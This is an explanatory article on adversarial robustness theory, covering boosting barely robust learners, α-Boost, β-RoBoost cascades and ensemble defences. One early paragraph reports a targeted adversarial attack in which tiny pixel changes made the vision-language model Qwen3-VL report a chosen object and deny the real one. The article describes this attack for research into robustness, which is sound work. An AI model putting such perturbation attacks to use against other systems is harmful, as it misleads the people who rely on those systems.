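# Weak-to-strong adversarial robustness: when robustness on some inputs can be extended to almost all inputs

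## What do "barely robust" and "strongly robust" mean?

Weak-to-strong adversarial robustness is a problem in learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms generalize from examples. It concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign a label to an input such as a photograph, and adversaries who alter the input slightly to get a wrong label. Existing training methods tend to produce classifiers that withstand such alterations on some inputs but not others. In 2022, the best classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, withstood small pixel changes on about 66% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and on about 38% in the much larger ImageNet. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) reports these figures and asks whether a training method that succeeds on only a small share of inputs, say 10%, can be used to build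 a classifier that withstands alterations on nearly all of them.

Robustness on some inputs can provably be extended to almost all inputs if it already holds against a stronger adversary (one with twice the reach, if reach is a distance) and the learning method makes few errors on unaltered inputs. Robustness on half of the inputs against the original adversary is not enough in general. Many families of classifiers, however, don't require partial robustness as a starting point. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) showed that if a family has finite VC dimension (a measure of richness, defined below) and contains a fully robust classifier, then achieving robustness on almost all inputs takes about as many examples as ordinary learning.

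In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) changed each pixel value in a photograph of a dog on stone steps by at most 4/255 (1.6% of the full intensity range). Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, then reported a tabby cat lying on the steps. The researchers had chosen the cat in advance and had full access to the model's internals. For 38% of 469 image pairs, with the same limit on pixel changes, they got the model to name the chosen object, confirm its presence and deny that the original object was there.

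Such inputs are known as adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described them as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Their best-known picture, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), shows a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a change nobody would notice. They explain such errors as the sum of many small effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An adversary who shifts every pixel by a small amount s, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by s·m·n. Because n is large, this total can be large even if each shift is invisible. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why the definition includes the term "worst-case".

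### Perturbation sets and robust risk

The theory works with a set X of possible inputs, a set of labels (here plus and minus) and, for each input x, a perturbation set U(x), which contains all the inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. For images, U(x) is usually the set of all z that differ from x by at most γ in every pixel. But the definitions don't depend on a distance, and Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, requires only that U(x) never be empty. In what follows, the adversary may also leave x unchanged, so U(x) always contains x.

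A natural input is one that comes straight from the data distribution D, with no adversary in between. The natural error of a classifier h is the share of natural inputs that it gets wrong:

natural error of h = Pr( h(x) ≠ y ), for (x, y) from D.

The robust risk replaces the single input x by everything the adversary could make of it:

R(h) = Pr( there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y ), for (x, y) from D.

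An input x counts fully toward the robust risk R(h) if h misclassifies even one z in U(x). The "robust accuracy" reported in benchmarks is an estimate of 1 − R(h). If an attack succeeds on 38% of inputs, the robust risk is at least 38%, and it could be higher because a better attack might find a misclassified z for some of the remaining 62%. If the adversary cannot change the input, U(x) contains only x and the robust risk equals the natural error.

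A separate notion tracks steadiness without regard to truth. The robust region of h is the set of inputs on which h gives one constant label across the whole perturbation set:

Rob(h; U) = { x : h(z) = h(x) for every z in U(x) }.

This formula does not include the true label, so an input can lie in the robust region even if h gives the wrong label throughout U(x). An input therefore adds to the robust risk if h's label changes somewhere in U(x), or if h is constant there and wrong. A classifier with a robust region of probability 0.1 and a natural error of 0.01 may thus have a robust risk as high as 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91.

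In a small example used in much of what follows, the inputs are points on a line and the adversary can move any input by at most γ = 1. The distribution D has just two natural inputs, 0 with label plus and 2.5 with label minus, each with probability one half. The perturbation set of 0 runs from −1 to 1 and that of 2.5 runs from 1.5 to 3.5, so they do not overlap. A classifier that labels points below 1.25 plus and all others minus has zero robust risk. If the cut moves to 2.2, the natural error is still zero, but the adversary can shift 2.5 to 2, which the classifier labels plus, so the robust risk rises to one half.

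Can any classifier have zero robust risk? That depends on the distribution. A distribution is robustly realizable if the true labelling rule, which the literature calls the target concept c, has zero robust risk itself:

Pr( there is a z in U(x) with c(z) ≠ c(x) ) = 0, for x from D.

Natural inputs with different labels then never share a perturbation, because c would have to give the shared point both labels. (This can fail on a set of inputs of probability zero.) For balls of radius γ on the line, plus and minus inputs must therefore lie more than 2γ apart. The two example points are 2.5 apart, which is more than 2. If the minus point had been at 1.8, the adversary could have reached 0.9 from either side, and no classifier could have been safe at both points.

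This is a real assumption about the data. Blum and colleagues note that, for linear classifiers with perturbations of bounded Euclidean length, it amounts to requiring that a plane separate the two classes with some margin. They also cite earlier measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which images of different classes were a non-negligible distance apart. These measurements make the assumption plausible for those images at small radii, but they cannot establish it for every image the distribution might produce.

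### The enlarged perturbation set

A classifier in use receives z and has no record of the x from which the adversary started. The same z may have many possible origins, and the inverse map collects them:

U⁻¹(z) = { x : z is in U(x) }.

Now start from an input x, let the adversary go to any z in U(x), and gather every input from which that z was also within reach. The result is the enlarged perturbation set of x:

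U⁻¹(U)(x) = the union of U⁻¹(z) over all z in U(x) = { x′ : U(x) and U(x′) have a point in common }.

So x′ is in the enlarged set of x exactly when an adversary could move both inputs to the same point, making them indistinguishable.

If U(x) is the ball of radius γ around x, then U⁻¹(U)(x), the set of inputs that share a perturbation with x, is the ball of radius 2γ around x. If x and x′ share a perturbation z, then z is within γ of each, so x and x′ are at most 2γ apart by the triangle inequality. Conversely, if x and x′ are at most 2γ apart, their midpoint is within γ of each, so they share a perturbation.

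Blum and colleagues state the doubling for any metric, but the second step needs a midpoint, which some metric spaces lack. For example, on the whole numbers with γ = 0.5, every ball contains only its own centre, so no two inputs share a perturbation, yet the ball of radius 1 contains three numbers. In ordinary space with any of the usual norms, midpoints exist and the statement holds. More generally, if the adversary can add to x any vector from a symmetric set B (one that contains −v whenever it contains v), the enlarged set is x + B + B, which is everything the original adversary can reach in two successive moves.

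In the example on the line, the enlarged set of 0 runs from −2 to 2 and that of 2.5 runs from 0.5 to 4.5, so the two overlap between 0.5 and 2. No classifier can be right at both points and constant on both enlarged sets, since every point in the overlap would need two labels. The cut at 1.25, which was perfect against the original adversary, now has neither natural input in its robust region for the enlarged set, because its label changes between 0 and 1.5 and between 2.5 and 1. The cut at 2.2 has a higher robust risk but does better by this measure. It labels every point from −2 to 2 as plus, so 0 lies in its robust region for the enlarged set, although 2.5 does not.

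### Learners, boosting and VC dimension

A learner is an algorithm that turns training examples into a classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri define it as a map from a finite sequence of labelled examples and a new input to a label, so fixing the examples gives a classifier. Changing the sample, or the distribution it is drawn from, generally changes the classifier. Adversarial training, the most successful method in practice, is a learner that fits a network to the training examples and to perturbed versions of them. Its idealized form, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), picks from a fixed class the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training data.

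How much data a learner needs depends on how rich the class is, and the standard measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points plus or minus, some classifier in the class produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. For example, the class of all cuts on the line, with plus below the cut and minus from there on, has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single point but no pair, because no cut gives minus to the left point and plus to the right one. In ordinary learning, with no adversary, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

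Boosting turns a poor learner into a good one. It starts with a learner for two labels that does only slightly better than a coin toss, but does so on any data distribution. A boosting procedure calls this learner repeatedly on data reweighted or filtered towards the inputs that are still difficult, then combines the resulting classifiers, for instance by majority vote. Between 1988 and 1997, Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund developed this idea to the point where it could raise accuracy from barely above one half to arbitrarily high. Blum and colleagues wanted to boost robustness in the same way, starting from a learner that is already accurate on natural inputs but lacks robustness to perturbations.

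### The two guarantees

The goal is the simpler of the two to state. A learner (ε, δ)-robustly learns a labelling rule c with respect to U if there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D on which c has zero robust risk, the learner, given that many independent examples from D with labels from c, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier h with

Pr( there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x) ) ≤ ε.

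A strongly robust learner can do this for any ε and δ above zero, however small. Here ε is the robust risk we are willing to accept, and δ is the probability of failure we allow because the sample may be unrepresentative. For example, ten draws from the two-point distribution above all land on the same point with probability 1/512, and no learner can be expected to succeed on such a sample.

The starting material is a barely robust learner. A learner (β, ε, δ)-barely-robustly learns c with respect to U⁻¹(U) if there is a sample size m(β, ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D on which c has zero robust risk with respect to U, the learner outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier h that meets two conditions at once:

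Pr( h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in U⁻¹(U)(x) ) ≥ β, and

Pr( h(x) ≠ c(x) ) ≤ ε.

Here β is the share of natural inputs on which h must be steady, and it may be tiny. The letter ε has a new meaning and now bounds the natural error, which is measured without an adversary. The probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the sample and, in the published version of the definition, any randomness in the learner.

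Both definitions are stated for a single rule c. If the learner knew c, the strong definition would be trivial to satisfy, because the learner could ignore its data and output c. The definitions become meaningful when one learner must succeed for every c in some class without being told which c generated the labels.

The second definition uses U in its assumption about the data and the enlarged set in its requirement on h, so the true rule c may fail that requirement. In the two-point example, any c that makes D robustly realizable must label everything from −1 to 1 plus and everything from 1.5 to 3.5 minus, so c is not constant on either enlarged set. A barely robust learner therefore has to return a different predictor, such as the cut at 2.2, which agrees with c on the natural inputs but differs from it at some points between them.

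Neither condition guarantees much by itself. A classifier that always predicts plus has a robust region covering all of X for any perturbation set, so it satisfies the first condition with β = 1, but in the example it is wrong half of the time. A classifier can satisfy the second condition by making no mistakes on natural inputs, even if an adversary can flip its prediction on every one of them. Together, the conditions guarantee only that h is both robust and correct on a share of at least β − ε of inputs, because the natural errors may all fall inside the robust region. This bound is vacuous unless ε is smaller than β.

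### Why one classifier is not enough

Suppose a single classifier h is accurate on nearly all natural inputs, and is guaranteed to be constant on the enlarged set for 10% of natural inputs. It doesn't follow that h is robust on any of the other 90%. We could change h's labels on perturbations outside the enlarged sets of the first 10%, and the guarantee would still hold. Calling h again gives no further information, because it returns the same labels.

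A learner can be run again on different data. Let D′ be the distribution D restricted to the natural inputs on which h was not robust. If c has zero robust risk on D, it also has zero robust risk on D′, because a failure with probability zero still has probability zero after restricting to a part of the data with positive probability. So D′ is also robustly realizable, and the learner's guarantee applies to it. The learner must therefore produce a second classifier that is robust on at least a β fraction of the inputs where h was not, with natural error at most ε on D′.

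In the example on the line, suppose the learner, given data from D, returns the cut at 2.2, which handles the point 0 and fails at 2.5. The restricted distribution D′ then consists of the point 2.5 alone, so any β above zero requires the new classifier to be constant from 0.5 to 4.5, and any ε below 1 requires the constant label to be minus. The classifier "always minus" meets both requirements. It was useless for D as a whole, but it works on D′, and a boosting procedure can combine it with the cut at 2.2.

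The words "every distribution" also rule out trivial learners. If 95% of natural inputs have the label plus, a learner that always returns the classifier "always plus" meets both conditions on that distribution, with β = 1 and ε = 0.05. It still fails the definition, because it is wrong on every input when the distribution contains only the minus inputs.

Barely robust learning is therefore a much stronger requirement than its name suggests. Blum and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training and similar methods meet it, that is, whether such a method keeps making progress when retrained on the examples where its last classifier was not robust. The leaderboard figure of 66% on CIFAR-10 does not answer this question, because it measures one classifier on one distribution, and only against U, not the enlarged set.

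## What if the learner is already robust on more than half of the inputs?

If a learner's classifiers are robust and correct on more than half of the inputs, ordinary boosting against the original adversary lowers the robust risk as far as we like, without the enlarged perturbation set.

A classifier is robustly correct at x if it gives the true label at every z in U(x). With β now measured against U itself, the classifier is again guaranteed to be robustly correct on at least a β − ε share of inputs, so the condition to check is β − ε > 1/2. Blum and colleagues give the condition as β > 1/2, which leaves out the natural errors. The difference matters only near the threshold. For example, β = 0.52 with ε = 0.05 guarantees robust correctness on only 47% of inputs, which is less than the required half. This guarantee, too, has to hold on every robustly realizable distribution.

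### α-Boost, step by step

The standard procedure is α-Boost, from a textbook by Schapire and Freund. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro applied it to the robust risk in 2019. α-Boost takes a training set S and a learner. Given m₀ examples from any robustly realizable distribution, the learner returns, with probability at least 2/3, a classifier with robust risk at most 1/3.

1. Give every training example the same weight, 1/|S|.
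2. Draw m₀ examples according to the current weights and run the learner on them. If the resulting classifier is robustly correct on less than two thirds of the total weight, draw again.
3. Multiply the weight of each example that this classifier handles robustly and correctly by e^(−2α). Leave the other weights alone, then rescale so that they all add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T classifiers, and output their majority vote.

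With α = 1/8, the factor e^(−2α) is about 0.78. If the first classifier fails on exactly one third of the examples, that third carries 39% of the weight in the second round. Step 2 needs few redraws. With ten tries per round, the chance that any of 333 rounds fails is below 0.6%. The harder part of step 2 is deciding whether a classifier errs anywhere in U(x), which an attack alone cannot settle.

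A majority vote of classifiers resists the adversary at x if more than half of the voters are robustly correct at x. Whichever z in U(x) the adversary picks, those voters all give the true label at z, so the true label has a majority.

It remains to show that every training example ends up with such a majority. Let N(x) be the number of rounds whose classifier is robustly correct at x. Ignoring the rescaling, x finishes with weight e^(−2αN(x))/|S|. In each round at least two thirds of the total weight shrinks by the factor e^(−2α), so the total falls to at most 1 − (2/3)(1 − e^(−2α)) of its previous value. One example cannot weigh more than all of them together. Taking logarithms, and using 1 − e^(−2α) ≥ 2α − 2α², gives

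N(x)/T ≥ 2/3 − (2/3)α − ln|S|/(2αT), for every x in S.

At α = 1/8, the first two terms sum to 7/12 and the last is 4 ln|S|/T. We need the last term to be smaller than 1/12, so T must exceed 48 ln|S|, and T = 1 + 48 ln|S| is enough. That is about 333 rounds for 1,000 training examples and 665 for a million.

The same calculation works for a learner that is robustly correct on any share p above one half. With the best choice of α, the number of rounds must exceed 2p ln|S|/(p − 1/2)². For p = 2/3 this gives α = 1/8 and the factor 48, as before. With 1,000 examples, the procedure needs about 3,040 rounds at p = 0.55 and more than 70,000 at p = 0.51. At p = 1/2 the bound stays at or below one half for any number of rounds. The rounds have to run one after another because each set of weights depends on the previous classifier. The bagging method that Montasser analysed avoids this dependence.

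### From the training set to new inputs

So far the vote is perfect only on the training data. The step to new inputs relies on sample compression. A classifier determined completely by a few training examples cannot easily fit all the rest by luck. If the learner is deterministic, the m₀ examples drawn in each round determine that round's classifier, so k = m₀T examples determine the whole vote.

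Take any one choice of k examples and the vote that it determines. If the vote has robust risk above r, it handles all of the remaining |S| − k examples robustly with probability at most e^(−r(|S| − k)). There are at most |S|^k ordered choices. Adding up the probabilities, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ a vote with no robust errors on S has

robust risk ≤ (k ln|S| + ln(1/δ)) / (|S| − k).

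Since T grows only like ln|S|, the bound shrinks roughly like m₀(ln|S|)²/|S| and slowly goes to zero. If the learner needs m₀ = 20 examples, the bound is useless with 1,000 training examples, because k would be 6,660. With a million examples, the robust risk is at most about 19%, and with ten million, about 2.5%. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual risk may be much lower.

### Why a vote fails below one half

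In one example, five natural inputs x₁ to x₅ are equally likely, and the adversary can replace each xᵢ only with zᵢ, so U(xᵢ) = {xᵢ, zᵢ}. The learner can return any of five classifiers, all correct on every natural input. The first is also correct on z₁ and z₂ but wrong on the other three alternatives. The second is correct on z₂ and z₃, and so on around to the fifth, which is correct on z₅ and z₁.

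Each classifier is robustly correct on 40% of the inputs. Whatever weights a booster assigns to the inputs, the five classifiers are robustly correct on 40% of the weight on average, so at least one reaches 40% or more. The learner can therefore meet a guarantee of β = 0.4 and ε = 0 in every round. But three of the five classifiers are wrong at each zᵢ, so their majority vote has a robust risk of 100%, compared with 60% for each classifier alone.

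Weighting the votes unequally doesn't help. Any three of the five inputs include two that share no robust classifier. The classifiers robust on one of these two inputs and those robust on the other are therefore separate groups, which can't both hold more than half of the votes. So no weighting is robust on more than two inputs, which a single classifier already achieves. If each classifier were robust on three neighbouring inputs (60%) instead of two, the equal vote would be robust on all five.

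Still, each input in the example has two classifiers that are robust there. Counting votes doesn't use this fact, but a rule for choosing the right classifier at each input would. Blum and colleagues give such a rule for learners that are robust on the enlarged set, and they prove that no method works in general when β = 1/2 at the original set.

### Voters that fail in different places

The vote above fails because all the classifiers that are not robust at xᵢ misclassify the same point, zᵢ. If they misclassify different points, a vote can be robust even though none of its members is. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-dimensional example. The input is 0, its label is plus, and the adversary can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Each available classifier outputs minus on one interval of length 0.1 in that range and plus elsewhere,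 so none is robust at 0. But if three of them have intervals that don't overlap, at most one is wrong at any point, so their vote is right throughout the range.

This suggests a weaker requirement on the classifiers. α-Boost needs a single classifier that withstands every perturbation of more than half of the examples, by weight. Zhang and colleagues first fix a probability distribution over perturbed examples, then require a classifier that does better than chance on it. With two labels, its accuracy must be at least (1 + τ)/2 for some fixed τ > 0. The classifier may depend on the distribution, and it need not withstand perturbations that the distribution leaves out.

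They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for some weighted vote to be robustly correct on the whole training set. The argument treats the problem as a zero-sum game between a player who chooses the voting weights and an adversary who chooses perturbed examples. By the minimax theorem, one mixture of classifiers does well on every perturbed example exactly when, for every mixture of perturbed examples, some classifier does well on that mixture. The five-input example fails this condition because every classifier is right only 40% of the time on an even mixture of z₁ to z₅.

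With more than two labels, the condition can be refined further because random guessing is right well under half the time. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, score a classifier on an example paired with one particular wrong label. The loss is −1 if the classifier is robustly correct, +1 if the adversary can induce that wrong label, and 0 if the adversary can induce only other errors. If, for some fixed γ > 0, the learner achieves an average loss of at most −γ on every distribution over such pairs, then some weighted vote of the learner's classifiers is robustly correct on all the training data.

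For two labels this again means being robustly correct on at least (1 + γ)/2 of the weight. For ten labels the share can be smaller on some distributions. Suppose a classifier is robustly correct on 30% of examples, and the adversary can push it to just one of the nine wrong labels on each of the rest. When all the pairs have equal weight, its average loss is −0.3 + 0.7/9 = −0.22. The booster can then move its weight to the wrong labels that the adversary reached, and the learner must do well there too.

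Checking this condition requires a separate search for a perturbation for each wrong label, which means 999 searches per example with 1,000 classes. Abernethy and colleagues therefore also give a version that counts all wrong labels alike and needs only one search, but it brings back the one-half threshold, whatever the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues show that even the version that treats wrong labels separately requires more of the classifiers than their own condition does.

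### What the ensembles achieved

Abernethy and colleagues trained ensembles of five small networks, each starting from the parameters of the last, and compared them with one larger network trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, an ensemble of 32-layer networks had a robust accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 46% for a single 110-layer network. On ImageNet, the ensemble had 14% and a 50-layer network had 11%. The ensembles took a fraction of the time to train.

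The theorem explains little of this gain. To save memory, training used the earlier networks' scores only on the unperturbed image, so it did not track how they respond to an attack. On ImageNet, even the finished ensemble was robust on far fewer than half of the test images.

A year later, Zhang and colleagues ran both boosting methods with five 18-layer networks and the same limit of 8/255. Their method raised robust accuracy from 51.9% after one network to 54.4% after five, and natural accuracy from 81.3% to 86.2%. The best run of the earlier method reached 53.3%. Training five such networks jointly as one wide model gave 51.7%, and a single 152-layer network gave 52.3%, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

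A gain of two and a half percentage points is far from the near-perfect robustness in the theorems, but five rounds are too few to test them properly. By the bound above, α-Boost would need about 28,000 rounds with a learner that was robustly correct on 52% of the weight, however the 50,000 training images were weighted. The convergence guarantee for margin boosting is weaker still. For images with 3,072 pixel values, it guarantees a positive margin only after hundreds of millions of rounds. Ensemble defences also have a poor record against attacks designed for them. For example, Zhang and colleagues themselves broke one from 2020.

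Later work has looked for other ways to keep voters from failing together. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies votes among models that fit the data about equally well. If the models' errors on a perturbed input are independent, and each model is again wrong with probability below one half, the chance that the vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of models. With five independent voters, the vote is wrong with probability 0.32 if each voter is wrong with probability 0.4, and 0.68 if each is wrong with probability 0.6. Independence is a strong assumption when an adversary can search for a perturbation that fools most of the voters at once, but a second theorem in the same paper allows weak correlations.

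Another approach certifies the vote itself and does not ask whether each voter is robust. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input and computes a Euclidean radius within which the vote cannot change, from the probabilities p_A and p_B of the two leading labels:

R = σ · √( −2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) ).

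Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a certified radius of 0.67σ, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.10σ. Penalizing the networks' weight matrices during training modestly increased the certified radius on four image datasets.

Voting also multiplies prediction time. *CEAR* (2026), a method for certified ensembles, combines five networks trained to imitate teacher networks. It reports 162 to 171 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, depending on how the votes are combined, compared with 33 seconds for a single smoothed network. *Learning from Peers* (2025) trains the members of an ensemble together, but its results still depend on the balance between natural and perturbed examples. Putting five times as much weight on the natural ones gave 89.1% natural accuracy, while the reverse weighting gave the best robustness.

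## How is robustness on a small fraction turned into robustness almost everywhere?

β-RoBoost, the algorithm that Blum and colleagues designed for barely robust learners, doesn't take a vote. It trains classifiers one after another, each on natural inputs outside the robust regions of all the earlier ones. To label an input, it then uses a single classifier from the sequence. The difficulty lies in picking that classifier, because robustness is a property of the original input x, and at prediction time the algorithm sees only z.

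### The selective classifier

Suppose a classifier h receives z. The adversary may have started from any input in U⁻¹(z), the set of inputs that have z among their perturbations. If h gives all of these inputs the same label, it doesn't matter which of them was the original. If h gives them different labels, the original does matter, and z alone does not determine it. The selective classifier G built from h labels z only in the former case:

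G(z) = y, if h(x′) = y for every x′ in U⁻¹(z);

G(z) = abstain, otherwise.

If U(x) is a ball of radius γ around x, then U⁻¹(z) is the ball of radius γ around z, so G labels z exactly when h is constant within distance γ of z. The rule checks h on every x′ in X from which the adversary could reach z, including inputs that never occur in practice, because the algorithm has no access to the distribution D. It doesn't use the true labels either, so if h always predicts plus, G never abstains and is wrong on every minus input.

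Two facts about G carry the whole argument.

If x is in the robust region of h for the enlarged set, then G(z) = h(x) for every z in U(x), so G never abstains on U(x).

To prove this, take any z in U(x) and any x′ in U⁻¹(z). Then x and x′ share the perturbation z, so x′ is in the enlarged set U⁻¹(U)(x). By assumption, h is constant on that set, so h(x′) = h(x). This holds for every x′ in U⁻¹(z), so G gives z the label h(x).

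For any input x, robust or not, and any z in U(x), G either gives z the label h(x) or abstains.

This holds because x is in U⁻¹(z). If h gives every input in U⁻¹(z) the same label, that label must be h(x).

The proof of the first fact needs the enlarged set. If h were constant only on U(x), it could give a different label to some x′ in U⁻¹(z) outside U(x), and G would then abstain at z. This happens in the two-point example, where the inputs are 0 (plus) and 2.5 (minus) and the adversary can move either by up to 1. The cut at 1.25 has zero robust risk, but its selective classifier abstains from 0.25 up to 2.25, because h takes both labels within distance 1 of each of those points. The adversary can therefore force an abstention by moving 0 to 0.5, or 2.5 to 2. β-RoBoost would make no progress with a learner that returned this classifier in every round.

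The converse of the first fact also holds. If G never abstains on U(x), then for each z in U(x), h gives every point in U⁻¹(z) the label h(x). The union of these sets U⁻¹(z) is the enlarged set of x, so x is in the robust region. An input is therefore outside the robust region exactly when the adversary can force G to abstain, and the algorithm can use abstentions to decide which examples it still has to handle.

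### The algorithm

β-RoBoost takes a source of labelled examples from D, a barely robust learner with share β, a target robust risk ε and an allowed failure probability δ. It sets the number of rounds to T = ln(2/ε)/β, rounded up. In each round the learner gets m examples, enough for it to reach a natural error of at most ε′ = βε/2 with failure probability at most δ/(2T), and in any case at least 4 ln(2T/δ).

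1. Train a classifier h₁ on m examples from D and build its selective classifier G₁.
2. In round t, draw new examples from D. Keep an example only if each of G₁, …, G₍t−1₎ abstains on at least one perturbation of x. Go on until there are m kept examples.
3. Train h_t on the kept examples and build G_t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T classifiers. Stop earlier if step 2 uses up 4m/ε draws before it has found m examples to keep.
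5. Output the cascade. Given z, it tries G₁, G₂ and so on in order and returns the first label that it gets. If they all abstain, it returns some fixed label.

Step 2 draws new examples in every round, so once the earlier classifiers are fixed, the kept examples are independent draws from D_t, the distribution D restricted to the inputs outside all the earlier robust regions. D_t is robustly realizable because D is, so the learner's guarantee applies to it. β-RoBoost therefore doesn't need the compression argument, which α-Boost needs for its guarantee on new inputs because it keeps reusing one training set.

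Step 2 filters examples without using their labels. If h₁ predicts the same wrong label for x across the enlarged set, the filter drops x and no later classifier trains on it. Keeping x would not help, because the cascade would still return G₁'s wrong label at every perturbation of x. Later classifiers cannot correct these mistakes, so the learner has to be accurate on natural inputs from the start.

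The filter can also keep more points than necessary. The perturbation that makes G₁ abstain may differ from the one that makes G₂ abstain, so the filter can keep an x even if each perturbation of x is labeled by at least one of them. A narrower filter would keep x only if a single perturbation makes all the earlier selective classifiers abstain at once. The proof below also works for the narrower filter, but that filter would require a joint search over all the classifiers, whereas β-RoBoost can check them one at a time.

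For neural networks and a target radius γ, Blum and colleagues suggest training a network to be robust at radius 2γ, removing the training examples where it succeeds, training a second network on the rest, and so on. This recipe filters a fixed training set instead of drawing new data, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. It also requires a way to certify that a network gives the same prediction throughout a ball, which can take a lot of computation.

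Selective classifiers work in the example with five inputs, where voting failed because the majority was wrong at every zᵢ. Only xᵢ and zᵢ itself could have become zᵢ, so a selective classifier labels zᵢ if its underlying classifier gives both the same label, and otherwise abstains. The selective classifier built from the first classifier labels z₁ and z₂ and abstains at the other three. The one built from the third labels z₃ and z₄, and the one built from the fifth labels z₅ and z₁. Together they label all five zᵢ, always correctly, so a cascade of the three has zero robust risk.

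### The cascade on the line

In the two-point example, suppose the learner first returns a classifier h₁ that labels points up to 2 as plus and points beyond 2 as minus. Like the cut at 2.2, h₁ has no natural error but a robust risk of one half. Its robust region for the enlarged set contains 0 but not 2.5.

The selective classifier G₁ uses the values of h₁ on the interval from z − 1 to z + 1 to classify z. It labels z plus if z is at most 1, minus if z is above 3, and abstains in between. It never abstains on perturbations of 0, which run from −1 to 1. The adversary can make it abstain on 2.5, by moving it to 2, for instance. The filter therefore drops every copy of 0 and keeps every copy of 2.5.

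In the second round, the training data consist of the point 2.5 alone, so the learner must return a classifier h₂ that is minus throughout the interval from 0.5 to 4.5. G₂ then labels every z from 1.5 to 3.5 minus. Together, the two selective classifiers handle every perturbation of both points:

| Received z | Original input | G₁ | G₂ | Label from the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | plus | not needed | plus |
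| 1.5 to 3 | 2.5 | abstains | minus | minus |
| above 3, up to 3.5 | 2.5 | minus | not needed | minus |

The robust risk is zero after two rounds. Between 1 and 1.5 the cascade's label depends on what h₂ does below 0.5, but the adversary can't reach those points from either natural input.

The cascade has to try h₁ before h₂ because the guarantee for h₂ covers only the inputs that h₁ left over, and h₂ may be wrong on the others. For example, if h₂ is "always minus", its selective classifier never abstains, so a cascade that tried it first would label every input minus and be wrong at 0.

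### Why the risk is at most ε′/β + (1 − β)^T

Call a natural input uncovered after t rounds if it lies outside the robust regions of h₁, …, h_t for the enlarged set. Let u_t be the probability of such an input, with u₀ = 1. In round t the learner trains on examples from D_t, so h_t's robust region contains at least a share β of the inputs that were still uncovered. Hence

u_t ≤ (1 − β) · u₍t−1₎, and so u_t ≤ (1 − β)^t.

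Suppose the cascade mislabels some perturbation z of a natural input x. x may still be uncovered after all T rounds. The proof counts all such inputs as errors, which adds at most (1 − β)^T to the error bound.

Otherwise x is in the robust region of at least one classifier, so at least one selective classifier labels z. Let G_t be the first that does. By the second fact about selective classifiers, its label is h_t(x), and since that label is wrong, h_t misclassifies the unperturbed x. The earlier selective classifiers all abstained at z, so by the first fact x lies outside all the earlier robust regions and is one of the inputs to which the learner's accuracy guarantee for round t applies. The probability that a natural input is uncovered after t − 1 rounds and misclassified by h_t is at most u₍t−1₎ · ε′, which is at most (1 − β)^(t−1) · ε′.

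Adding this up over the rounds gives a geometric series:

robust risk ≤ ε′ · (1 + (1 − β) + … + (1 − β)^(T−1)) + (1 − β)^T ≤ ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

With ε′ = βε/2, the first term is ε/2. Since 1 − β is at most e^(−β), the second term is at most e^(−βT), which equals ε/2 when T = ln(2/ε)/β, so the total is at most ε.

The first term no longer depends on the adversary, because every error under attack on a covered input is a natural error of one of the classifiers, and the learner's guarantee already limits those errors. But dividing by β loosens the bound when β is small, since a small β means many rounds and each round adds a classifier with its own natural errors. If ε′ is as large as β, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Blum and colleagues leave open whether the permitted natural error must shrink with β.

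The proof doesn't depend on the number of labels, so the same algorithm and bound hold for any number of classes. β-RoBoost works for any β above zero, including values below one half, because one classifier that is robust at x is enough as long as the others abstain or are right.

The bound limits the share of inputs on which the cascade fails but doesn't certify the cascade at any particular input. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) construct a case in which one classifier in a cascade is certified at an input, but the cascade changes its label at a nearby point because an earlier classifier is certified there with a different label. The two classifiers then also disagree on the original input, so one of them makes a natural error there. The term ε′/β accounts for such errors.

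### A worked case

Suppose each call to the learner is only guaranteed to cover a tenth of the inputs still uncovered (β = 0.1), and the target robust risk is also 0.1. β-RoBoost then calls the learner 30 times, since ln(20)/0.1 is 29.96. Up to 35% of the inputs may still be uncovered after ten rounds, 12% after twenty, and 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%, after thirty.

The permitted natural error is 0.1 × 0.1/2 = 0.005, or one input in 200. The first classifier may therefore add at most 0.005 to the risk, the second 0.0045, the third about 0.0041, and so on. These contributions total at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, however many rounds there are. Adding 0.042 for the uncovered inputs gives a bound of about 0.092 on the robust risk.

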